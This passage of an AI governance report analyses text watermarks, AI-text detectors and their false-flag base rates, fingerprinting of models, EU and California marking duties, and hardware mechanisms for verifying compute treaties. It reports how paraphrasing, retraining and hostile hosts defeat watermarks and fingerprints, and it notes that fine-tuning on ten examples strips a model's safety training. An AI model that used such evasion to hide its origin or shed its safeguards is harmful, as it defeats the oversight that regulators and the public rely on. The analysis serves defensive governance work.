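With δ = 2, the odds of a green token rise by a factor of e², about 7.4. If the model gives "cold" (red) and "mild" (green) a 50% chance each, the chance of "mild" rises to 88%. If the model gives a red token a 99.9% chance, such as "York" after "New" in an article about Broadway, that token still has a 99.3% chance. The bias therefore barely changes text where only one continuation makes sense. This preserves the text's accuracy, but it also means that quotations, computer code and lists of facts carry very little watermark.

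The detector needs the key but not the model. It recreates the green list at each position and counts how many tokens are green. If the text has *T* tokens, *G* of them green, and a share γ of the vocabulary is green each time, the score is

*z* = (*G* − γ*T*) / √(*T*γ(1 − γ))

An unmarked text of 200 tokens should have about 100 green tokens, with a standard deviation of about 7. A marked text with 130 green tokens, or 65%, would score 4.2, which fewer than one in 50,000 unmarked texts would reach. A tester who accepts false positives on 1% of unmarked texts would flag any 200-token text with at least 117 green tokens. A text of only 40 tokens with the same 65% share would have 26 green tokens and a score of 1.9, too low to flag.

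The formula assumes that unmarked text behaves like a series of coin tosses, but repeated phrases can break this assumption. *Robust Text Watermarking for Large Language Models via Dual Semantic Embeddings* (2026) therefore sets its test thresholds from the scores of real unmarked texts by the same model.

### Editing and paraphrase

Changing one word affects two positions in the count, because each word also determines the green list for the next. Light editing leaves most of the pattern intact. *Analyzing and Evaluating Unbiased Language Model Watermark* (2025) replaced tokens at random in text marked by KGW with δ = 2. The detector still identified 92% of the texts when a tenth of their tokens had been replaced, and 62% when three-tenths had been.

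A paraphrase changes far more. If it leaves only a third of the neighbouring pairs in the 200-token example intact, the expected count of green tokens falls from 130 to 110, and the detector misses the text. In the same study, the paraphrasing model DIPPER reduced detection of KGW to 1.4%. Detection was still 35% for a variant that uses one green list for the whole text, even with a much smaller bonus of 0.5. But a fixed list is easier for an attacker to work out, since the same words are always too common.

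Newer watermark designs do better than KGW, but paraphrasing still makes them considerably harder to detect. *DMark* (2025) marks the output of diffusion language models, which can fill in words in any order. *WoE Wrote It?* (2026) marks the output of mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their weights for each token. *OpenMarkX* (2025) tests watermarks for models that anyone can download.

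| Watermark | Who rewrote the text | Texts still detected |
|---|---|---|
| *DMark*, best version | DIPPER, on a mild setting | 73% |
| *DMark*, best version | GPT-5-nano | 51% |
| *WoE Wrote It?*, on a DeepSeek model | Qwen2.5-7B | 57% |
| *WoE Wrote It?*, on OLMoE | Qwen2.5-7B | 35% |
| *OpenMarkX*, two watermarks | Qwen3.5-9B, once | 25% and 32% |
| *OpenMarkX*, two watermarks | Qwen3.5-9B, three times | 12% and 17% |

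*DMark* and *OpenMarkX* set their thresholds to flag 1% of unmarked text, but a paraphrasing attack might change that rate. *WoE Wrote It?* checked this by paraphrasing innocent text in the same way, and its detector flagged at most 1.1% of it.

Better detectors recover some of the loss. *Stability-Aware Feature Design for Robust Watermark Detection in Machine-Generated Text* (2026) reports catching 64% of texts after eight rounds of paraphrasing, against 24% for an ordinary detector, with a false-positive rate of at most 5%. Eight rounds badly damaged the text, so few people would have reason to go that far. One pass through a small free model costs almost nothing and hides about half of the texts or more in most of these tests.

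### What a flag proves about one person

Suppose a university runs 10,000 essays through a detector that catches 80% of AI texts and wrongly flags 1% of human ones. If students used AI for 10% of the essays, the detector catches 800 of those 1,000. It also flags 90 of the 9,000 human essays, so about 90% of its 890 flags are right.

If students used AI for only 1% of the essays, the same detector correctly flags 80 and wrongly flags 99. Only about 45% of its flags are right, so a university that punished everyone it flagged would punish more innocent students than guilty ones. The chance that a flag is right depends on the share of essays written with AI, which the university usually doesn't know.

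The same calculation applies to commercial detectors that look for AI-like writing and need no watermark. In June 2026, Epoch AI tested three of them on 495 passages by established authors, all written before ChatGPT. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none, while Originality.ai flagged 19 (4%), 16 of them fiction. All three caught at least 99% of AI passages written from a simple prompt. When the AI had five samples of an author's work to imitate, the detectors missed 10–18% of its passages overall and 24–29% of those in scientific writing.

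Zero errors in 495 passages is an excellent result, but the true error rate could be as high as about 0.6%. At that rate, if 1% of texts were AI-made and the detector caught 90% of them, four in ten flags would be wrong. The uncertainty is somewhat larger because the 495 passages came from only 99 authors, and a detector that misjudges one passage by an author may well misjudge the others.

A person's risk of being falsely flagged grows with each check. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of honest essays and its errors are independent, a student who hands in 50 of them has about a 40% chance of being flagged at least once. Someone with an unusual style may be flagged more often, because the same trait can trigger the detector every time.

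A university, employer or court should therefore not punish anyone because of a flag alone. It can treat the flag as a reason to look at drafts, editing history or the writer's knowledge of the subject. A watermark allows a stricter threshold, such as one false flag in a million, but the 200-token example would then need about 134 green tokens, and the marked text with 130 would go undetected. Even a correct flag shows only that the words came from a model, which the student may have had permission to use for translation.

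The same detector is quite good at measuring how much AI text there is overall, because its errors largely cancel out over many texts. In the second case, it flags 1.79% of the essays. Subtracting the 1% false-positive rate and dividing by 0.79 (the difference between 80% and 1%) gives the true share of 1%. A regulator could use this method to check, without accusing anyone, whether AI text is flooding a platform.

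### Watermarks inside open weights

A few lines of software add the bonus for green tokens after the model has calculated its scores, so the bonus is not part of the weights. Anyone who downloads the weights can run them without those lines and produce text with no watermark. *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs* (2025) therefore says that most progress in text watermarking does not apply to open models.

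A watermark can also be built into the weights, so that the model is more likely to produce certain words without any added software. A scheme called GaussMark adds a secret pattern of small random changes to the weights, and a detector uses the pattern to test whether a text fits it. *MarkTune* (2025) strengthens this signal with further training that rewards detectable text and penalises loss of writing quality. It reports quality and detection close to those of watermarks added by software, and good resistance to edits and to later changes to the weights.

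A user can train the model further to remove the watermark, and many others do so for unrelated reasons. *OpenStamp* (2026) tests both cases on Llama-2-7B, including 2,500 steps of training on about 60 million tokens of web text. It also tests compressing the weights to 8 or 4 bits. It cites an earlier finding that training a model to follow instructions can weaken the watermark in its answers while leaving it strong in general text, which is a problem because most people use models to answer requests.

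Even an attack with the 60 million tokens is mild, because a determined user could run one a hundred times as large. At the usual estimate of six operations per weight per token, the 60 million tokens take about 2.5 × 10¹⁸ operations, which one of the chips in the earlier training example performs in under two hours.

Users can also evade detection without retraining the model, by rewriting its output with another model. In the *OpenMarkX* tests, one rewrite reduced detection to 32% or less. Detection fell to 0–3% when the attackers also had the secret key or detector and could choose the least suspicious of eight versions. So far, a watermark in the weights mainly catches users who don't try to remove it. That is still better than one that disappears when the user changes software, but developers cannot add it to models that people have already downloaded.

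### Recognising the model

A fingerprint needs no preparation by the developer because it uses traits the model already has. *AdaptPrint* (2026) distinguishes white-box methods, which examine a model's weights or internal values, from black-box methods, which use only its answers to questions.

An investigator who has a model's weights can compare them directly with those of a known model, or feed both models the same inputs and compare the values inside them, which tend to stay similar after further training. *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* (2026), a survey, warns that such methods may struggle to separate closely related models. An investigator might establish that a model descends from Llama but not which version it started from.

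Black-box checks suit a regulator who suspects that an online service runs a modified copy of a restricted model. *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (2025) searches for odd prompts that make a known model consistently prefer one of two tokens. On 100 such prompts, a model that agreed only by chance would match about 50 times, and the probability of 75 or more matches would be less than one in a million. Unrelated models have often learned from the same web pages and may agree more often than chance, so real tests need a higher threshold. The paper reports high detection rates and almost no false positives across five base models and around 700 suspects, even after further training and compression.

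*SetPrint* (Han, Kang and colleagues, 2026) instead compares how two models' answers change when each question is altered slightly. It records how each model's answer shifts relative to that model's average shift, then checks whether the same alterations cause similar shifts in both. On the LeaFBench benchmark, this method beat other black-box methods that need no training.

Black-box results are less reliable overall, according to *Reading Between the Lines* (2025), because answers vary between attempts. A service can also limit the number of questions or hide the token probabilities. These problems arise even when the host isn't trying to prevent identification, and *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (2025) shows that a host that is trying can defeat popular fingerprinting schemes.

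A fingerprint links one model to another, so it could be used to test whether the model answering is the one named in a TRACE record. It can't show which model wrote a particular paragraph. In July, Hugging Face had records of thousands of actions but no access to the model behind them, so it could not query the model to check its fingerprint.

### Marking duties in the EU and California

Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires providers of generative AI to mark audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable way, so that others can detect them as AI-made. The duty has applied since 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since 27 July, gave systems already on the market until 2 December to comply, and that extension has now ended. The Slovenian regulator AKOS explains in *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* that the extension never covered the other transparency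 duties. Since August, organisations have had to disclose deepfakes they make with AI, as well as AI text they publish on matters of public interest, unless a person reviews the text and somebody takes editorial responsibility for it.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, published on 10 June 2026, describes how to comply. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign has to convince national authorities that its own measures are adequate. By 18 November, the Commission had listed 103 signatories of the section for providers, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, but not Midjourney or xAI.

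For images, audio and video, the code normally requires two layers, signed metadata and an invisible watermark. Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026) explains that free-form text needs only a watermark, and only if it is longer than 200 tokens. Even above this length, the code acknowledges, detection may be less reliable than for longer passages, according to PPC Land's *Google signs EU AI code*. The law firm PLMJ notes in its summary that the code reserves the detection of text watermarks for specialists. This restriction is sensible given the base-rate problem, since a public tool would encourage teachers and employers to act on single flags. The final code also softened its requirements for marks built into the model itself.

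California's AI Transparency Act took effect on the same day as the EU duty. It applies to generative AI services with more than a million monthly visitors or users and covers images, video and audio, but not text. Providers must put a hidden disclosure in the content and offer users a visible one, according to Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026). They must also provide a detection tool. In August, lawmakers were already considering changes to several of these requirements, according to TechInformed's *California AI Transparency Act becomes operative*.

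| Date | EU | California |
|---|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | Marking duty for new systems, and disclosure of deepfakes and some published text | Hidden disclosures, optional visible ones and free detectors from large providers |
| 2 December 2026 | Marking duty for systems on the market before August | |
| 1 January 2027 | | Large online platforms must check content for provenance data |
| 2 February 2027 | Signatories must make their watermark detectors work together | |
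| 1 January 2028 | | New cameras and recorders must offer a hidden disclosure |

The February deadline could help fact-checkers. IPTC (2026) points out that they now have to upload an image to each company's tool separately, whereas shared access would let one program check the image with all of them, even if its metadata has been removed.

Early compliance was poor. Indicator and the human rights group WITNESS looked at 13 companies above California's threshold in August for Indicator's article *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools*. Seven appeared to have no public detector. Only one of the other companies' detectors recognised all the images from its own company's generator. Gonzalez notes in Compliance Week that the attorney general, city attorneys and county counsel enforce the requirements in California. Washington state plans similar requirements from January.

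## How ready each mechanism is, and how long deployment takes

Companies in Europe are already legally required to mark AI images, while nobody has built a chip that securely meters its own work. The other mechanisms fall between these two in readiness. Ansari's April 2026 review is the fullest attempt to compare the hardware mechanisms. He collected proposals published since 2022 and merged those that overlapped, which left 20 mechanisms. Seven monitor computing, six verify claims about it, and seven enforce rules.

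### The scale and the ratings

Technology readiness levels (TRLs) run from 1, an idea, to 9, a system proven in operation. Ansari groups them into four tiers:

- **Currently deployable** (TRL 7–9): a functional prototype or a production system exists.
- **Near-term** (TRL 4–6): engineers still have work to do, but need no fundamental research.
- **Requires R&D** (TRL 2–3): the idea is technically plausible but has no working prototype.
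- **Speculative** (TRL 1): nobody has a clear way to build it.

Where his sources disagreed, he took the lower rating. He based the ratings on his own reading of public documents, without consulting a panel of experts, and notes that chip makers or intelligence agencies may have made more progress in secret.

A mechanism's readiness depends on the adversary it faces, so the table lists the adversary with each rating. For example, Ansari considers workload classification deployable when the operator cooperates, but only near-term when the operator tries to evade it. He did not rate every mechanism in the table. Entries marked "estimate" apply his scale to the prototypes described earlier.

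| Mechanism | What exists today | Adversary it withstands | Main missing step | Readiness, and who assigns it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attestation of chips and software | Commercial products for up to eight GPUs | Remote intruders, but not an owner with physical access | Physical protection, and coverage of a whole cluster | Ansari: near-term using commercial products, R&D against hostile owners |
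| Location by delay | Rudimentary prototype on the H100 | Ordinary smugglers | Tests against an owner with private cables | Ansari: near-term |
| On-chip metering, licences and off-switches | Circuit designs, and counters without protection from the owner | None yet | A manufactured chip for attackers to test | Ansari: R&D |
| FlexHEG | Open designs for the guarantee processor | None yet | A complete device in its enclosure | Ansari: R&D |
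| Proof of training | Reruns of small models | None at frontier scale | Exact repetition of large runs | Ansari: R&D |
| Reruns of inference | Exact reruns of a model with four billion weights | Developers who misreport recorded work, in the laboratory | An auditing room that both sides trust | Estimate: TRL 4 |
| Zero-knowledge proofs of inference | Proofs for a model with 13 billion weights | Developers who misreport a request chosen for proof | Much greater speed | Estimate: TRL 4 |
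| Network taps that hash traffic | Commercial taps, and a schematic of a hardened device | Unknown | A full-speed device for attackers to test | Estimate: TRL 3 |
| Power sensors and workload classification | Sensors on single GPUs, and simulations of whole sites | Operators who use known disguises | Trials on busy commercial servers | Ansari: deployable with a cooperative operator, near-term otherwise |
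| Cloud billing records | Routine collection by each company | Careless customers | Sharing between companies | Ansari: deployable |
| Chip registries and customer checks | Sales records, and identity checks at some companies | Careless companies | Common records across borders | Ansari: near-term |
| Physical inspection | Established practice in nuclear and chemical arms control | Most companies, and some states if inspectors use seals and signed challenges | Trained inspectors with a right of access | Ansari: deployable |
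| Whistleblowing and interviews | Programmes in other fields | Depends on the loyalty of accomplices | Legal protection and private channels | Baker and colleagues: closest to ready |
| Credentials and session records for agents | Specifications and early software | Outsiders who alter records, but not a dishonest operator | Evidence that the operator does not control | Estimate: TRL 5 |
| Provenance data and watermarks | Wide commercial use | People who don't try to remove them | Resistance to editing and paraphrase | Estimate: TRL 8, for cooperative users |

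Ansari gave attestation a low rating partly because confidential computing did not yet support jobs on several GPUs. He took this from an older source, and NVIDIA's products now support jobs on eight. The low rating against hostile owners still holds, because the TEE.fail attack lets an owner extract the keys with cheap equipment. Developers who want to cooperate can already use these products. Baker and colleagues report that Britain's AI Security Institute used confidential computing in a pilot with the developer Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined, to run safety tests without exposing either side's material.

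Baker and colleagues are more cautious than Ansari about hardware. They describe six layers of verification, each of which could in principle verify compliance with an agreement on its own: security features in the chips, network taps, analog sensors such as power meters, whistleblowing, interviews, and national intelligence. They expect states to be able to get around all the hardware layers until research makes substantial progress. The methods that rely on people could provide some assurance with little preparation, though how much is unclear. Ansari's list covers only hardware, so it omits whistleblowing and interviews, which are among the options that need the least preparation.

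In July 2025, Harack and colleagues rated whole agreements instead of devices. They judged that rules on data-centre computing could not be verified at the time, but could be after five years of serious effort. They answered "maybe" on whether agreements on detecting and responding to AI emergencies could be verified after the same effort, and saw only limited prospects for checking rules on AI weapons.

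### Are the treaty mechanisms the least mature?

Ansari's own ratings only partly support his main finding that the mechanisms most needed for treaties are the least mature. He builds a treaty regime around on-chip metering, proof of training, FlexHEG, off-switches, physical inspection and supply chain controls. The first four require R&D, but he rates physical inspection as deployable, along with monitoring chip factories and restricting their equipment. He also considers power monitoring and chip registries well suited to a treaty, and coarse versions of both are usable now or soon. Treaty partners could therefore count chips and inspect buildings fairly soon, but they lack a reliable way to check what the chips computed or to stop them from running.

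Prototypes published since April 2026 have narrowed this gap for inference. Neither Cankaya's exact reruns nor the pilot Amodo is building needs a new chip. Work on the tap itself has progressed less, and the device by Cankaya and colleagues is still a schematic.

Detection of undeclared work has also improved. Ansari wrote that no published study had measured how often power-based detection of training raises false alarms. Kimpson measured this rate for one GPU in a November experiment, and Kimpson and colleagues simulated it for whole sites. These results justify a TRL of only about 4, because nobody has yet repeated them in a working data centre.

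Proof of training is still far behind. In early 2025, *Verde* estimated that a cryptographic proof takes at least 10,000 times as much computing as the computation it proves, and cited a figure of about 15 minutes to prove a single training step of a small network. Newer protocols reduce what a developer has to record, but the tests described earlier used models much smaller than those a treaty would cover. None of the new prototypes is a chip that meters or licenses itself. Ansari's finding therefore still holds for training and on-chip enforcement, but is weaker for inference.

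### Waiting for new chips

Ansari takes his timetable for on-chip mechanisms from Aarne and colleagues, who estimated that leading chip firms would need 18 months to 4 years to develop them. The new chips would then take another 4 years to become sufficiently widespread. A full programme that began in January 2027 would finish between mid-2032 and the start of 2035.

Governments can impose such a mechanism only while a few companies in cooperative countries make nearly all advanced chips. Ansari estimates that this period will end in about 2032 on pessimistic assumptions and 2036 on optimistic ones. If it ends in 2032, even the fastest programme would come slightly too late. Both dates are rough judgements, but they give governments little reason to postpone the research.

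The case for waiting for on-chip features is that a chip has direct access to its own code and data. Outside methods have to infer what the chip is doing from network traffic, power use or testimony, which leaves room for error and evasion. Baker and colleagues think on-chip features could eventually leave the smallest margin of error. A chip that blocked forbidden work would also do so in a hidden data centre with no network taps.

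They are much less confident that anyone can secure such chips. The same chip would do the work and check it, so a manufacturer that wanted better security might have to delay the whole product or accept lower performance. Manufacturers usually can't repair a flaw in the silicon after production, so fixing one could mean replacing millions of chips. Certification is a poor guarantee of security. In 2020, a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module that had a high security certification.

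### Adding equipment to existing sites

Cankaya's June 2026 design needs no new chips, because inspectors would add its taps, auditing clusters and guards to existing data centres. He specifies that installation should take weeks or months and cost less than 10% of the monitored hardware, ideally less than 1%. Nobody has shown that an installed system can meet these requirements.

Cankaya estimates in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that the upfront cost of tapping a data centre's links to the outside world would be less than 0.01% of the cost of the data centre. This assumes that total traffic is at most about a hundred times the expected flow of requests and answers. The estimate doesn't cover taps on the much faster links inside the data centre, which would probably need to be phased in.

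Some parts have long been in commercial use. Deutsche Börse, which runs the Frankfurt stock exchange, used 60 network devices to copy and timestamp its traffic, and about 100 American telecoms companies have probes for lawful interception. Other parts would be harder to supply quickly. The best filters for stopping data from leaking through power lines are made in small numbers, and workers assemble and test them mostly by hand. Cankaya thinks a treaty would probably require the traffic-rewriting device to be built as fixed circuitry, which nobody has done yet.

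He also suggests using memory challenges as evidence. The verifier fills a machine's memory with random data, then demands samples of it under a tight deadline. A machine that kept a hidden program would lack room for all the data and would have to fetch some of it from elsewhere, which takes longer. Filling the fast memory of a group of servers would interrupt work for tens of minutes, or for hours if the disks were included. Amodo has begun experiments, but Cankaya knows of no demonstration that the timing can distinguish one server's memory from its neighbour's.

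Even if installation at one site is quick, covering a country or the world could take years. Fifty trained teams, each needing two months per site, would take between 13 months and nearly four and a half years to equip the estimated 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts. For anything beyond a pilot, Harack and colleagues' figure of five years for development and installation therefore seems more realistic than "weeks or months".

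Retrofitting is still the better place to start, because it doesn't require a new generation of chips, and because inspectors can replace a faulty tap. Its great weakness is that it covers only sites the verifier can enter. The two routes also overlap. Baker and colleagues expect the strongest network taps to need redesigned hardware next to the chip, which a manufacturer would have to supply.

### What the old chips could still do

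A mechanism built into new chips does not cover chips already sold. If the world's installed computing power grows 2.5-fold a year, every new chip has the mechanism, and owners keep their old chips, the total after four years will be 2.5⁴, or about 39, times what it was at the start. The old chips will then account for 1/39 of it, about 2.6%.

The result depends heavily on the assumed growth rate. After four years, old chips would still provide 20% of computing power at 1.5-fold annual growth, 6% at 2-fold and 1.2% at 3-fold. Chips from manufacturers that never joined could easily matter more. If they made up a tenth of new computing power, the uncovered share at 2.5-fold growth would be about 12%.

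At the American supercomputing centre's replacement rate of 0.45% a year, fewer than 2% of the old chips would fail in four years. Even a small share of chips can do a lot of computing. If the 20.2 million chips in Epoch AI's count were as fast as those in the earlier example, 1% of them could finish a training run of 10²⁵ operations in about a day and a half.

The stock of old chips would also grow during development, because manufacturers would keep selling ordinary chips. If the stock's computing power grew 2.5-fold a year, it would reach four times today's level after 18 months and 39 times after four years. Shortening development by a year would therefore reduce the uncovered computing power by 60%. Faster sales of the new chips afterwards could not achieve that reduction.

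How much this matters depends on the rule. Ansari cites an estimate that the computation used to train frontier models has doubled about every six months. If that continued, the largest runs would need 256 times as much after four years. If the largest run now takes 100,000 of today's chips, the largest run then would need 25.6 million of them for the same length of time, more than exist now. There would soon be too few old chips to train the largest models. But under a fixed threshold such as 10²⁵ operations, someone could use old chips to break the rule for as long as the chips worked, so such a rule also needs a register of old chips and inspections of the sites that hold them.

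### Four settings

*Domestic law* can start with the records that cloud companies already keep for billing, such as chip type, hours used and network layout. Ansari combines these records with customer checks, workload classification, attestation and a licence for large training runs. A regulator can also demand documents and fine companies that lie, so it can accept weaker technical evidence than a treaty partner can.

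Its main difficulty is that a customer can spread one job over several companies. BLOOM, an open language model, took 5.8 × 10²³ operations to train. Ansari cites a RAND analysis in which a developer could in theory hide such a run as 58 separate jobs of 10²² operations each. Each company can warn the regulator when a customer's chip-hours approach a limit, but somebody has to add up the customer's chip-hours across companies. Developers with their own data centres don't appear in these records at all.

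Ansari recommends location tracking, remote attestation, export controls and controls on chip-making equipment for an *agreement between two states*. This combination suits the United States and an ally that buys American chips, but it suits the United States and China badly, since neither is likely to trust signatures from the other's manufacturers. They would do better to start with inspections, chip counts and retrofitted taps that both sides can examine. Either country would probably refuse remote disablement if it gave the other continuing leverage.

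A *treaty among many states* needs the strongest evidence, because some members will have no intelligence service able to check the results. Ansari's most ambitious proposal is multiparty control, in which a large training run could start only after every required government had signed its approval. He rates it speculative. It has no prototype, and nobody has settled what should happen if one government fails to answer.

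*Industry self-regulation* has the fewest tools. Companies can keep records, offer attestation, set internal licensing rules and refuse customers, but they can't compel a chip maker to redesign its products or a competitor to share data. They can still run the pilots that every other setting needs, because a willing company can let testers attack its equipment without waiting for a law.

Ansari suggests starting with domestic law, then moving to two-party agreements and finally a treaty, and compares this order to nuclear arms control. Nuclear arms control did not strictly follow this order, since states signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968, four years before the United States and the Soviet Union first agreed to limit their own strategic arsenals. Work on a treaty can therefore begin while domestic systems are still incomplete.

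### Tests before purchase

Ansari advises governments to fund mechanisms that still need research and not to legislate as if they existed, since a rule that nobody can enforce damages the regulator's credibility. A buyer can apply the same caution by making payment depend on tests that the supplier does not run:

1. **Attack by an owner.** An independent team keeps several units for at least six months, tries every attack that the supplier has not excluded in writing, and publishes what it finds. Cankaya points out that a real attacker could rehearse in secret on copies, so the team needs the same freedom. If it succeeds, the attack must leave a mark that inspectors find without being told where to look.
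2. **The worst disguise.** The testers design new ways to cheat after studying the detector. The buyer asks for the detection rate on the most successful one. At least 300 independent attempts without a miss are needed for 95% confidence that the detector misses fewer than 1% of such attempts.
3. **False alarms at full scale.** Suppose the buyer can investigate one false alarm a week at a site with 3,000 sensors. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher, all 3,000 must run for three weeks of honest work without a false alarm. Collecting the same evidence from one sensor would take 173 years.
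4. **Ordinary operation.** The system runs for a month at full traffic on the customer's own workloads, through repairs, power failures and software updates. It must account for every gap in its records. For exact reruns, the supplier repeats the comparison after each update.
5. **Leaks to the verifier.** The developer's experts try to extract secrets through every permitted output, including deliberate faults. Cankaya warns that even a few leaked bits could matter, so any leak above the agreed limit fails the test.
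6. **A complete drill.** Testers secretly plant several violations and several harmless faults. The inspectors have to find the violations, tell them apart from the faults and reach a documented verdict. For the training run in the earlier example, they have less than 96 days, including the time it takes to get permission to enter the building.

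## Whether the mechanisms keep working as AI and politics change

A system can pass all of those tests on delivery and still be useless five years later, because governments change, training gets cheaper, models spread, new chip makers appear and signature schemes break. Each of the five durability tests covers one of these changes.

### Political will

In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its safety policy, which it could do without anyone's permission, and dropped a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

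Laws and treaties can be short-lived too. Gomes (2026) notes in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that the US government introduced the AI Diffusion Rule, which capped exports of computing power, in January 2025 and withdrew it in May. In *Introducing Plan A*, Alexander (2026) describes a proposal by the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, for the United States and China to control AI chips jointly. He points out that the nuclear agreement with Iran barely lasted two years.

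Installed hardware looks sturdier, because nobody can revise a chip by publishing a new document. What happens after a repeal depends on the mechanism:

- Attestation keeps working, because cloud customers still want it, but the regulator no longer receives the reports.
- A network tap keeps hashing traffic until the operator unplugs it, which is now legal.
- A licensed chip stops when its allowance runs out, unless somebody renews it.

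Licensing comes closest to binding a later government, since the chips would stop working if that government did nothing. But whoever holds the signing key can issue an allowance so large that no chip will ever use it up, so a new government that controls the licensing authority could remove the limit on every chip within days.

Sharing the key among governments makes this harder. According to Gomes, FlexHEG would let a group of states set a chip's rules together. If any three of five governments could issue a licence, a government that repealed its own law couldn't free its chips alone, and halting any country's chips would take three refusals. Plan A would go further and eventually let either the US or China halt the work in a data centre at any time. A US president who left the agreement would then have to expect China to stop American chips. That would bind future presidents more tightly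 than a treaty does, but few governments would give a rival that power.

Even a shared key wouldn't restrain a government with its own chip industry for long. The United States could order NVIDIA to make chips without the lock, and US government laboratories could try to remove the lock from old ones. A country that imports all its chips can do much less. The hardware therefore constrains importers more than exporters, and when a powerful state leaves the agreement, the hardware mostly gives the others some warning and time to respond.

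### Cheaper training

Most of these mechanisms are meant to detect large amounts of computation, and better algorithms keep reducing the amount needed for a given result. If the computation needed for a fixed capability falls threefold a year, a task that takes 10²⁶ operations now will take 10²⁶ / 3⁴, or about 1.2 × 10²⁴, in four years. A 96-day run would then need 370 of the chips in the earlier example instead of 30,000.

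The result is very sensitive to the assumed rate:

| Yearly fall in computation | Chips needed for 96 days after two years | After four years |
|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 7,500 | 1,900 |
| Threefold | 3,300 | 370 |
| Fivefold | 1,200 | 48 |

Prices suggest that the rate may vary widely between tasks. Gomes cites an Epoch AI analysis in which the price of running a model at a given level of performance fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level. These prices are for inference and also reflect cheaper chips and competition between sellers, so they probably overstate the fall in the computation needed for training. But a developer with a limited budget also benefits from cheaper chips, and Gomes puts the fall in hardware costs at about 30% a year. At $2 per chip-hour, the 10²⁶ task costs about $139 million today. After four years of falling computation needs and hardware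 costs, it would cost about $410,000.

The best argument that rules based on computing power will still work is that developers tend to use efficiency gains for larger training runs, so the most capable model at any time should still need a large, visible cluster. New dangers would appear there first, giving governments some time to prepare before others could reproduce them cheaply. If the computing power needed to match a given model's capabilities falls threefold a year, a hundredfold fall takes a little over four years.

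A model that can help somebody design a weapon can still do so after better models exist. A regulator could lower the threshold each year, but a threshold near 10²⁴ operations would cover sites with a few hundred chips, which inspectors have little chance of finding. Alexander acknowledges that once academic-grade hardware is enough to train a dangerous model, no agreement can work without trust, because anyone could be hiding a few scattered supercomputers. Plan A therefore aims to get what it needs from the agreement within a decade or two.

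Developers can also spread a run over many sites. In a later essay, *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* (2026), Alexander reports that the largest successful decentralised run reached only about 0.1% of frontier scale and still used specialised AI chips. Efficiency gains would let a run of that size achieve more. If a frontier run takes 10²⁷ operations, 0.1% of it is 10²⁴, which is almost enough for the 10²⁶ task after four years of threefold annual progress.

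Splitting 370 chips among four sites would make each site too small to detect with satellites, aircraft or electricity records. On-chip attestation, on-chip metering and records of who bought the chips would still work, because they don't depend on the size of a site. A distributed run is also slower and involves more people who might reveal it.

### Models that anyone can download

Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues that restricting open-weight models may reduce oversight more than it reduces risk. If governments block downloads and offer no alternative, he expects users to turn to informal channels, foreign cloud companies, or providers outside Western rules, where auditors see less than before.

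He also argues that restricting downloads would be unfair. Only 39 countries host public cloud regions, and only 30 of those offer GPUs. For most other countries, downloading a model that someone else trained is one of the few ways to run AI under their own control. Restricting downloads would also fail to fix a main technical weakness, which is that fine-tuning can remove a model's safety training. Researchers did this with as few as ten examples, for less than $0.20, and the method worked on a closed model that OpenAI let customers fine-tune as well as on an open one.

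Gomes would therefore allow wide distribution of weights and put the safeguards in the hardware, starting with three rules:

1. Every training run above a set amount of computing produces a signed record of the amount and the chips involved.
2. Models above a higher threshold run only as attested copies, so that nobody can duplicate them secretly.
3. Chips report regularly that they comply. A chip that misses its report loses some capabilities but doesn't shut down.

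Gomes's evidence that restriction drives activity out of sight is suggestive. In a survey he cites, 69% of 302 cybersecurity leaders knew or suspected that employees were using banned AI tools. This shows how people react to a ban at work, but the tools were public AI services, not downloaded weights. He also cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of NVIDIA chips. The smuggling supports his claim but weakens the case for his remedy, hardware governance, because smugglers can move chips out of its reach too.

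Ordinary computers are a bigger difficulty. Gomes acknowledges that tools such as Ollama and LM Studio run compressed models on consumer hardware, outside any cloud monitoring. A model with four billion weights, compressed to 4 bits each, takes up about 2 gigabytes and fits on a phone, and none of his three rules would cover it.

The first rule also would not catch the removal of safeguards, because this can take less compute than any workable threshold. Training a model with seven billion weights on ten examples of 1,000 tokens each takes about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations. One data-centre chip does that in a second, and a laptop that manages 10¹² useful operations a second would need about seven minutes.

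The second rule seems to contradict the rest of the proposal. Anyone who holds a model's weights can copy them, so a developer can tie a model to attested machines only by encrypting the weights and controlling the key. A model distributed that way is not open-weight in Gomes's sense, because its users depend on whoever releases the key. His plan would therefore restrict access to the most capable models.

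Governed hardware is more useful against large-scale misuse. Even at 4 bits per weight, a model with 100 billion weights takes up about 50 gigabytes, which is more memory than most home computers have. Running a thousand agents at once takes racks of servers, and someone who rents them leaves a record of an account, a payment and possibly an attestation. As home computers improve, though, more of the models that matter will run on them.

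Plan A would ban the training of new open-weight models after 2030. The ban would stop the stock of dangerous models from growing, but Plan A would not hunt down those released earlier. In mid-2026, Alexander expected open-weight models to match Anthropic's restricted Mythos model within 6 to 12 months. He admits that the ban would restrict freedom, though he doubts that companies would give away models that cost $10 billion to train.

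### Chips outside the scheme

A scheme run by the United States and its allies covers most AI computing today. Gomes cites Epoch AI data in which the United States had about three-quarters of the world's GPU cluster performance and China about 15%. But in China, Huawei designs its own chips and SMIC manufactures chips, and the United States can't force either company to build in a licence check. Gomes also quotes a warning that buyers who can't get the best chips will use more of the weaker ones.

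Plan A would bring Chinese manufacturers into the scheme from the start, and estimates that the two governments could locate 98.5% of existing chips. That looks optimistic given the public evidence, since Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators using sales records would fail to trace about a million chips, or 5% of the total. But governments that opened their companies' books to each other would have better information.

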